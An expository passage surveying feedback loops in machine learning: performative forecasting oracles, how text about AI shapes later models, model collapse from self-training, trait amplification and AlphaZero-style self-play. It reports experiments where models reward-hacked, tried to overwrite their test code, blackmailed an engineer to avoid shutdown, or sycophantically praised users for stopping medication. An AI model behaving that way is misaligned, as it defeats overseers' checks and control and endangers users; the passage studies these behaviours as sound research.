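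The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. When it gives the answer 1 in an ordinary round, the outcome averages 2. Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows this premise is false, so the answer describes the wrong situation whenever the reader's beliefs affect the outcome.

How much this matters depends on how the prediction is used. A town that asks about flooding may want to know what will happen if it does nothing. In the bank example, if depositors stay calm when the newspaper prints no forecast, the counterfactual answer is 0.05, and publishing it keeps them calm. But if they panic when no forecast appears, the answer is 0.99, and publishing it would cause a run, even though a published forecast of 0.05 would also have been accurate.

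The erased rounds also have to be free of the oracle's influence, which is hard to arrange. People who don't get an answer will rephrase the question and ask again. If they see the answer to one version, it can affect the outcome used to score the erased answer to another.

Other oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle that forecasts the probability of a bank run, and depositors panic if either forecast is 0.5 or more. When the first paper erases its forecast, people still read the second paper's. If that forecast is 0.99, the first oracle will learn 0.99 from its erased rounds, and the second will learn the same from the first. Each oracle's training correctly excludes the effect of its own forecast, but the two forecasts together still sustain the run. Predicting what would happen in a world with no oracles would avoid this, but nobody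 can collect training outcomes from such a world.

### Two predictors in competition

Another approach is to ask what would happen after each possible response to the forecast. If a forecast affects events only through people's response to it, it can't affect what happens once that response is specified. But the forecaster can still influence which response people choose.

In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, exactly 70% has the lowest expected squared error, but it leaves these patients without extra care. If the hospital asks for a separate forecast for each treatment, the best-scoring answer is 90% without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then sees no reason to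 give extra care, so no outcome shows that the forecast for extra care was false.

Hudson's remedy is to score each of two predictors by its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. For each treatment, the hospital acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose one predictor forecasts a 95% risk with extra care and the other reports the true 20%. The hospital acts on the 20% forecast and gives the patient extra care. The honest predictor's expected squared error is 0.16 and the other's is 0.7225, so the honest predictor's expected score is 0.5625.

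Exaggerating in the other direction fails too. If one predictor claims that only 5% of patients die without extra care, the hospital may withhold it, but then 90% die and that predictor loses the contest. When both predictors are honest, each scores zero whichever treatment the hospital picks, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards the predictable one. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule gives this incentive. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to rank them.

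The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. The predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. The list of options must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks which restaurant to visit but not which dish to order, the forecasts can still influence the choice of dish.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training gradient pass through the decision. With ordinary training, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate. Accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting. With competing predictors, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and so did the benefit. Competition also removed the steering from models that had already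 learned it. The scheme is designed for a decision-maker who can commit to one option. It could help a regulator decide whether to guarantee deposits, but it doesn't fit a case where thousands of depositors read a forecast in a newspaper and act separately.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig instead accepts that an oracle's answer will influence people, since that is why they consult it, and proposes removing the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers. The oracle would report a set of probabilities C, selected by a rule that its designers fix in advance.

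Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports C. A reader might narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so the report should hold up under every narrowing C′. The requirement is

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

Every value in the set is then a probability that some reading of the report would bring about, and no reading leads outside the set. Enlarging C never removes anything from the right-hand side. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a map with this property has a smallest fixed point, even if the map isn't continuous. The oracle reports this smallest fixed point.

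The calculation starts with the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer, and repeatedly adds the reactions to every subset found so far. In the bank example, if a refusal leaves depositors calm, the first value is 0.05. Reporting 0.05 also leads to 0.05, so nothing new is added and the report is that single number. If a refusal caused panic, the same procedure would give 0.99. The rule removes the oracle's discretion, but the answer still depends on what would happen after a refusal, because the procedure in effect starts retraining from the no-answer case.

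Heitzig gives the example of a start-up whose chance of success depends on what investors hear. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, while refusing to answer would make it 0.4. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.40, and leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that must include every self-consistent value gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. This favors none of the three values, but it is too wide to help the founder much. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so someone has to choose between them, but outsiders can at least inspect that choice.

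The larger practical difficulty is that the oracle must estimate f, the reaction to every report it might make, but can observe the outcome only for the report it actually makes. A designer who knew f well could simply find the fixed points and decide which to publish.

### Text about AI that shapes later AI

Language models learn from web text, including text about how AI systems behave or might behave. A model could learn from this text that powerful AI tends to be *misaligned*, pursuing aims its developers don't want, and then act that way itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. People would be part of the loop, because their writing about AI would change the next model's behaviour, which would then change what they write.

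In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues published an early experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers used a language model to write two large sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

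In the largest model they tested, further training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second set lowered it to 3.5%. The pattern wasn't uniform, since the first set failed to raise the rate in one model and the second failed to lower it in another. After light training on answer formats, one model also tried more often to overwrite the code that tested its programs, though only in 0.09% of cases against 0.02% without the documents. More realistic training on top removed nearly all of the serious misbehaviour and left some weaker effects. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they used an unusually large amount of text, 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other. (A token is a word or part of one.)

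In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the data from the start of training. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the text. In these documents, AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave either badly or well. They gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one.

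| Training text | Scenarios used to write the documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and only their effect carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. The benefit also survived further training as a chat assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, which isn't what we'd expect from a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. A forum post on the project, also titled *Alignment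 Pretraining*, adds that harmless later fine-tuning moved models back towards their earlier rates of misaligned action.

Tice and colleagues point out that two-choice questions are a crude measure, that their models were far behind the frontier, and that they couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random seeds. The documents about good behaviour also lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The comparison with filtered text doesn't isolate the effect of predictions about AI, because the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including science fiction with hostile non-human characters.

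The same documents did much less in a larger test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training models about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad examples, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the two models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In tests where models carried out tasks with tools, average scores didn't differ significantly.

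On one chat benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad examples even did better than the one trained on the good examples. The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suggest that any discussion of alignment might make the issue more salient to a model and help later training teach the right behaviour. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so a normal production model might respond differently.

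Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable benefit. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. In scenarios where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs with a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

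Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on the expectations about AI it learned from its original training text, many of them probably from science fiction. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on conversations in which the model gave careful advice about a user's ethical dilemma was more efficient than training on documents, and 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate of misbehavior across three such tests from 22% to about 1%. They don't know exactly which features of the stories matter, and they caution that their tests cover only a limited set of situations.

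The results from OpenAI and Anthropic are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail, and its later training reinforced the same principles. OpenAI's documents described various fictional systems, and its later training rewarded correct answers to technical problems. On a blackmail test, OpenAI also found that training on either set of documents substantially improved behaviour, and the good examples helped more. It seems that text about AI can shift a model's behaviour, but that later training often matters more and can reverse the expected effect.

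These experiments measured how documents change a model, but not how a model's behaviour changes the documents. The strength of the feedback is the product of the two effects. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding 1% of text about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by at most 6 percentage points. To sustain itself, that rise would have to lead people to write enough new stories to fill another 1% of the next model's training text, or about 5 billion tokens. This assumes that the new stories would match the test as closely as the synthetic ones did. On the other scenarios, the measured effect was zero. Runaway feedback of this kind therefore looks unlikely on the present evidence, though a steady bias from existing text is quite plausible.

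*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post responding to the experiment by Hu and colleagues, argues that public descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make those harms more likely. Developers could filter such text out of the training data, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that this may make models worse at helping with alignment research. It suggests training a separate, more closely guarded model for that work. Tice and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adding examples of AI behaving well than by filtering. Many of those examples describe the dangerous option in full before the AI turns it down.

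## Training a model on its own outputs

Engineers can train a language model directly on samples of the current model's output, without grading or filtering them, and repeat the process with each new model. If engineers could draw unlimited samples and fit them perfectly, the samples would have exactly the same distribution as the model that produced them. As Hardt notes, each new model would then be identical to the last.

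Every model, good or bad, is therefore a fixed point, and none of them is attracting. The slope of the update map is exactly 1, the borderline case of the slope test, so the loop neither corrects a disturbance nor enlarges it. In practice, the outcome depends on factors that the ideal case leaves out.

### How finite samples lose rare outputs

Suppose each round draws M samples from the current model, and the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly. An output that the current model produces with probability p will make up a fraction p of the samples on average, so its expected probability under the next model is also p. Its probability over successive rounds is therefore a *martingale*, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

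If a model produces an output with probability p, the fraction of that output among M samples varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/M. The next round of training starts from this fraction, so the output's frequency follows a random walk over successive rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated self-training this way and notes that the steps would vanish with infinite samples.

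If an output is missing from one round's samples, neither the next model nor any later one will produce it. In a round of M samples, an output of probability p has a (1 − p)^M chance of being missing. With 100 samples, an output of probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, while one of probability 0.05 has a 0.6% chance. Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this process is the same as a standard model of genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants by chance, even harmless ones.

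Diversity falls at a predictable rate. Let D be the chance that two random outputs of the model differ, which is 1 minus the sum of all the p². Sampling raises the expected value of each p² by the variance p(1 − p)/M. Added up over all outputs, these increases come to D/M, so

expected D after one round = (1 − 1/M) × D

With 100 samples, expected diversity falls by 1% a round, to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

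*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proved that the process ends with a model that always gives the same output. Because each output's expected frequency never changes, its chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency. An output that starts with probability 0.01 has a 1% chance of becoming the only output and a 99% chance of disappearing.

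Total collapse takes longer with more samples. If you trace each of the M samples back through the earlier samples it was copied from, the lines of descent all meet after about 2M rounds on average. With 100 samples, all the samples are therefore identical within about 200 rounds on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the same model to argue that total collapse poses virtually no present threat, because with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing it.

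That argument is much weaker for rare outputs. An output expected to appear once in M samples has about a 37% chance of being missed in the first round, whether M is a hundred or a trillion. Larger samples leave fewer outputs this rare, but there are always some. Increasing the sample size every round does help. If M starts at 100 and doubles each round, the total expected loss of diversity is only about 2%, however many rounds there are.

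In text, phrases tend to disappear before individual words. Riis ran the loop on a model that predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the two words before it. When a rare pair of words drops out of the samples, the model has to predict from the second word alone. Its text stays fluent but becomes more generic.

Large networks don't copy frequencies exactly, but a similar result holds for them. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that takes repeated gradient steps on its own samples. The model already fits its own distribution, so the average gradient is zero and each step leaves the parameters unchanged on average (they form a martingale). Entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, still falls on average if it is a concave function of the parameters along each step. Scattering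 the parameters around a point then lowers the average entropy below its value at that point.

Huang and colleagues tested whether entropy falls instead because training makes common outputs more common. They reversed the training, so that each sampled response became less likely. This usually spreads the outputs out, because common responses get most of the penalties. The theorem still predicts that average entropy will fall, and in their experiments occasional steep drops outweighed the increases.

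### How much fresh data is enough

Even a little outside data changes the result. Let λ be the share of each round's training data that the current model generated, and let the rest come fresh from the true distribution P*. With unlimited samples, Hardt's update is

P_(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t

This has the same form as the watch-time update without a penalty, with λ as the feedback strength, so after t rounds the error is λ^t times the initial error. The true distribution is now the only fixed point, and every starting model converges to it.

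The error can vanish even if the fresh share shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. The remaining error is the product of all the generated shares so far. If the fresh shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 after three rounds and 1/(t + 1) after t rounds, so the error vanishes. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or about 0.63, after three rounds and never falls below one half. Hardt proves that, as long as no round is entirely fresh, the error vanishes exactly when the sum of the fresh shares is infinite.

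With finite samples, the loop no longer settles on one model. Borkar proved that with any fixed fresh share, however small, the long-run average of the models is the true distribution, although each individual model is noisier than one trained on real data alone. In the example with M samples, one can set the diversity lost to sampling against the diversity that fresh data restores. The long-run expected diversity is then a fraction

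1 − 1/(M(1 − λ²) + λ²)

of the true value. With 100 samples a round, of which 10 are fresh on average, this is 95%. With one fresh sample it is still 66%, and with none it is zero.

Fresh data is less effective against systematic errors. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error from earlier work on self-training: finite samples, a model that can't represent the data, and imperfect training. The last two may shift the model in the same direction every round. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how real networks depart from pure drift and found a consistent bias in addition to the drift.

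If a fraction λ of the training data is generated and each fit adds the same error b, the total error settles at b/(1 − λ). That is ten times the error of a single fit when 90% of the data is generated, and a hundred times when 99% is. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a case of this in image generators that learn to remove noise. It finds that one kind of approximation error alone is enough to move the models progressively away from the real data, even with fresh data in every round.

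### Keeping the old data

So far, each round has discarded the previous round's data. Suppose engineers instead keep everything in one pool, and each round add r units of fresh data and g units of generated data. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its own output changes nothing, and only the fresh data can correct it. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − r/N, where N is the size of the enlarged pool. As the pool grows, each new batch counts for less. Hardt shows that the error falls only as a power of the number of rounds:

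error ∝ t^(−r/(r + g))

If 10% of the new data is fresh, halving the error takes seven more rounds when training drops the old data, but about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed when training keeps it.

Keeping old data protects against drift. When new samples make up a share α of the corpus, Riis's formula for the variance of a frequency includes a factor of α², so the expected loss of diversity in that round is α²/M instead of 1/M. If a pool starts with 100 samples and grows by 100 generated samples a round, α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and the losses add up to only about 0.6% over an unlimited number of rounds. Outputs already in the pool also can't disappear from it.

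Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed a pool with finite samples and no labels to show which data are real. They repeatedly fitted the mean and covariance of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if the fresh share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's share of the pool, has an infinite sum over all rounds. With batches of equal size, the batch added in round t is about 1/t of the pool. A fresh share of 1/t, which was enough when each round discarded the old data, is too small here because the sum of 1/t² is finite. A fresh share that shrinks like 1/ln t is enough.

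Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If less than half of the new data is generated, the squared error of the mean falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as it would with only real data. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as many samples when 90% of the new data is generated, and about 10^15 times as many at 99%. Detecting generated data would help most at these high percentages. In a pool of a million samples, with 90 to 95% of new data generated, removing all generated samples would raise the effective sample size about a thousandfold. With no fresh data, the error never disappears, but the expected squared error of the mean stays below twice that of the first fit.

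Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a pool of real and generated pictures. As long as some new pictures were real, every later version was better than the first. But when most were generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict. They suggest the simple training method and small model may be the cause.

### The model-collapse debate

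The public debate began with experiments that discarded the old data. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. They called the resulting deterioration *model collapse*. Their work appeared in Nature in 2024, and by then the popular press was warning that even small amounts of AI-generated text would eventually damage future models.

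According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the language models' error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues still called this collapse because later models produced text that the first model would never have produced.

They also proved that when each round refits a Gaussian to samples from the last one, the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the mean drifting away from its original value, not from the loss of the tails. In a typical run with 100 samples a round, the fitted variance shrinks by about 1% each time, so the distribution narrows and the mean settles at the wrong value. The expected distance still grows because the variance becomes very large in rare runs.

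Also in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on faces. In one experiment that added generated pictures to the existing data, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, a term they used for any increase in error. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used the term only for error that grows without limit, concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse. In their own experiments, error kept growing when new data replaced the old in each round, but not when the data accumulated.

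Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argued that replacing all the data is unrealistic, since people keep existing data after training a model. They expected no catastrophic loss of quality under realistic conditions, but they did expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, and they couldn't say how much.

In 2026, the main disagreement is about how much outside data is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are insufficient and that more is needed than earlier work implied. This is compatible with the convergence theorems if the fits are biased, because a small share of fresh data then keeps the error finite but possibly large. The answer also depends on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a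 model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model can count as collapsed even while it improves every round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

Some of the most dramatic results may also come from reusing the same random seed, the number that determines the sampler's random choices, in every round. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained small language models on their own text for three rounds. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed the seed between rounds, the share ended at 0.95.

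The fault was in the sampling software, which used one seed to give every prompt in a batch the same random draws. These draws favoured the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training made those words more likely, and reusing the seed then favoured them again. The samples therefore lacked the independence that the theory assumes. Giving each prompt its own seed prevented the fast loss in all seven models that had shown it. Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in data from one peer-reviewed study of model collapse.

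Fixing the seed did not make self-training safe. Of the eight models that Liu and Han tested with independent draws, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three rounds. The measure of unique word sequences did not detect the incoherence, because incoherent text can be very varied.

### Drifting towards the learner's preferences

In pure drift, the learner just copies frequencies, but a learner with preferences applies them in every round. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish analysed this for chains of Bayesian learners. Each learner starts with the same *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rules of a language. It hears some examples from the previous learner, updates its probabilities, picks a rule at random according to them, and produces examples for the next learner. In the long run, the probability that a learner uses a given rule equals the rule's prior probability,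 whatever language the first learner spoke.

Suppose speakers using rule A say "x" 80% of the time and "y" otherwise, while speakers using rule B say "x" 20% of the time. The prior probability of A is 0.7, and each learner hears one word. After "x" the probability of A is 0.90, and after "y" it is 0.37. A learner taught by an A speaker adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.80. A learner taught by a B speaker adopts A with probability 0.48. If the first speaker uses B, the next four learners adopt A with probabilities 0.48, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69, and the probability approaches the prior of 0.7.

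If a speaker's rule is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's rule is too, so the prior is a fixed point of the chain. Hearing more words slows convergence but doesn't change the limit, provided the words never identify the rule with certainty. The result depends on learners picking a rule at random, according to the probabilities they assign after hearing the words. With a prior of 0.9 for A, the probability of A is above one half whichever word a learner hears. If learners always adopted the most probable rule, everyone after the first speaker would use A, rather than 90% of learners in the long run.

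A training method's bias towards certain functions can come to dominate a model's predictions even without sampling. In *self-distillation*, engineers train a new model on the old model's predictions for the original inputs. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of regression methods, repeating this acts as increasingly strong regularisation. Each fit favours smooth functions, so it shrinks every component of the predictions, the jagged ones most. Only the first fit uses the true labels, so nothing restores what later fits remove.

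In a simplified version with a fixed penalty, the labels contain a smooth pattern of size 1, which is real, and a jagged pattern of size 0.5, which is noise. Each fit keeps 90% of the smooth pattern and 50% of the jagged one.

| Fits | Smooth pattern | Jagged pattern | Squared error against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the labels) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.052 |
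| 3 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.016 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.0005 | 0.424 |

The second fit improves on the first because it removes more noise than signal. Further rounds make the predictions worse, moving them toward the only fixed point, which is zero everywhere. A designer using self-distillation therefore needs to test against real labels to decide when to stop.

### Whether a model's habits grow

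These theories suggest different fates for a habit such as flattery. Under pure drift it is as likely to gain as to lose on average, while under a shared prior it moves towards whatever the learner already favours. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this on language models. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.)

They used seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss", misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misanthropy. They first trained a model on a small set of examples of one trait. Then they sampled responses from it, trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those responses, and repeated these two steps with each new model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly the trait appeared in answers to twelve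 test questions, from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

Traits mostly faded or stayed level when models were trained on chat responses. With 250 or 1,000 samples per round, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in separate runs it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, the lucky trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples and drew 30 or 40 samples per round, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

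Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, a small-scale imitation of learning from web text. They tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of the 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the main examples, the trait grew with 30 samples a round but not with 50.

Much of this looks like random drift combined with a pull towards the initial model. With only thirty samples, chance has a large effect, so the trait should grow in a few runs, and larger samples should keep it steadier. Restarting from the same initial model gives every generation the same tendencies, much as a shared prior does, which would explain why traits fade more often than they grow.

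The repeat runs partly support this reading. The researchers used new random seeds to rerun chat settings that had shown amplification. When they kept the original first model, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification again. The rate varied widely between traits, from none of 20 for lucky to 20 of 30 for hopelessness, so chance can't be the whole explanation. Some cases in the document runs also recurred with different batch sizes and learning rates.

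When the researchers retrained the first model as well, only one of 170 repeats showed amplification. This is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because retraining with a new seed often produced a first model that barely had the trait, leaving little to amplify. For hopelessness, the first model was so sensitive to its training that going from 14 to 16 starting examples took it from the 5% threshold for the trait to the 40% threshold.

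When a trait grew in these settings, the text usually became incoherent. One model with the "lucky" trait eventually produced almost nothing but emojis, and models with the "hopeless" trait repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this breakdown as a natural limit on amplification. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because those models stayed superficially fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

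*Direct preference optimization* gave a different result. It trains on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the chosen responses from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest version. They continued training the same model each round. Lucky and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although in one example the sentences became much shorter by the fourth round.

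When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly vanished. It appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second round.

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether each round of preference training restarts from the initial model. Let x be how much more of the trait the latest model has than the initial one, and suppose that one round adds kx to the trait in whichever model it starts from. If training continues from the latest model, x becomes (1 + k)x, which grows for any positive k. If it restarts from the initial model, x becomes kx, which grows only if k is above 1. With k = 0.5 and a starting value of 10, three rounds take x to 15, 22.5 and 33.75 if training continues from the latest model, and to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 if it restarts.

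Continuing training from the last model isn't enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also trained one model on its own documents without restarting and found no significant amplification. Imitation gives the model a target to copy, whereas the preference pairs always push it further from where it began.

### What this suggests about frontier training

The figure of 12 in 270 doesn't estimate how often traits would grow in a frontier model, because Roe and colleagues chose the grid of settings, many with tiny samples, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Real training uses far more data, so models should drift less, and it usually includes data from other sources, which would dilute a model's influence on its successor. However, a trait that grew by two points a round for six rounds would not have counted as amplification, though that growth could matter a great deal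 over many generations.

Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Roe and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a political bias grew when GPT-2, a much older model, trained repeatedly on its own articles. They also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that, in the Bayesian setting, biases in a model's prior must grow under repeated training. This growth doesn't contradict the fading of the seven traits, because the researchers added those traits by fine-tuning and then restarted from a model that mostly lacked them. But it suggests that a habit already present in the initial model could behave differently, which these experiments weren't designed to test.

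Training a new model from scratch on web text resembles the runs that restarted, but with a large amount of outside data added. Repeatedly updating a deployed model on user feedback is closer to the continual preference runs. Roe and colleagues think sycophancy could plausibly grow in that setting, since users may consistently prefer to hear that they are right. They recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another and tracking undesirable traits that people tend to rate highly. They also propose alternating preference training with training on a fixed, curated dataset, but have not tested whether this would stop the growth.

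## Training on the results of search and self-play

There is no particular reason to expect a model to improve by training on its own unfiltered outputs, because the target matches what it already produces. The model can improve only if something makes the target better than its usual outputs before it trains on them, such as a checker, a search, or extra time to revise.

The simplest method is to discard the failures. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If a checker removes the wrong answers and the next model fits the rest, that model will use algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward has the same target, which is the model's own distribution restricted to its successes.

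An ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so algebra stays three times as common as geometry. But with finite samples the ratio drifts, as it does in plain self-training, and one method can disappear. Huang and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the mix of correct answers. No penalty helps with a problem the model never solves, because there are no correct answers to learn from.

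### Search as a teacher

A search can find answers that the model would rarely give by itself. In *expert iteration*, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced for board games, the expert is a slow search and the apprentice is a fast neural network. Each round has four steps:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
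2. In each position, the search tries out many continuations, using the network to decide which moves deserve the most attention.
3. Engineers train a new network to give the search's moves immediately, without searching.
4. The new network guides the next search.

The third step is *distillation*, which means training a model to reproduce directly the outputs of a slower or better-informed system.

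Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network on a plain search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. Without searching, the network then won 87 of 162 games against that search. A new search guided by the network beat the plain one in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but a plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56% of games.

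In each round, the new network can't be expected to do better than the search it copies, so the most it can gain is the search's advantage over the old network. How much of that advantage it gains depends on how well it imitates the search.

The network's strength also depends on which output of the search it imitates. The researchers trained one network on the search's chosen move and another on the share of simulations that went to each move. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win 57% of games between them. When two moves are nearly equal, training on shares penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one.

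After further rounds, the search won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used the same number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. The training curves hadn't levelled off.

### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used a closely related loop in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, has a network that takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an expected result v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters.

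To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried often. The share of simulations that went to each move is a new set of probabilities, π. The program uses π to pick moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

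The sum runs over the possible moves, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. Suppose the network predicts v = 0.2 and gives three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The search allocates 60%, 30% and 10% of its simulations to them, and the player to move wins the game. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises v. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so training moves the probabilities towards 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

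The network influences π because it guides the search. The result z adds outside information, because the rules of the game don't depend on the network. Without z, the network and the search could keep producing the same wrong evaluation. But z still depends partly on the network, because the network influences which games the program plays. If both copies mishandle some kind of position in the same way, the results may never reveal the mistake.

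AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing. Most of the computing went into producing the training targets. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

### When the search stops helping

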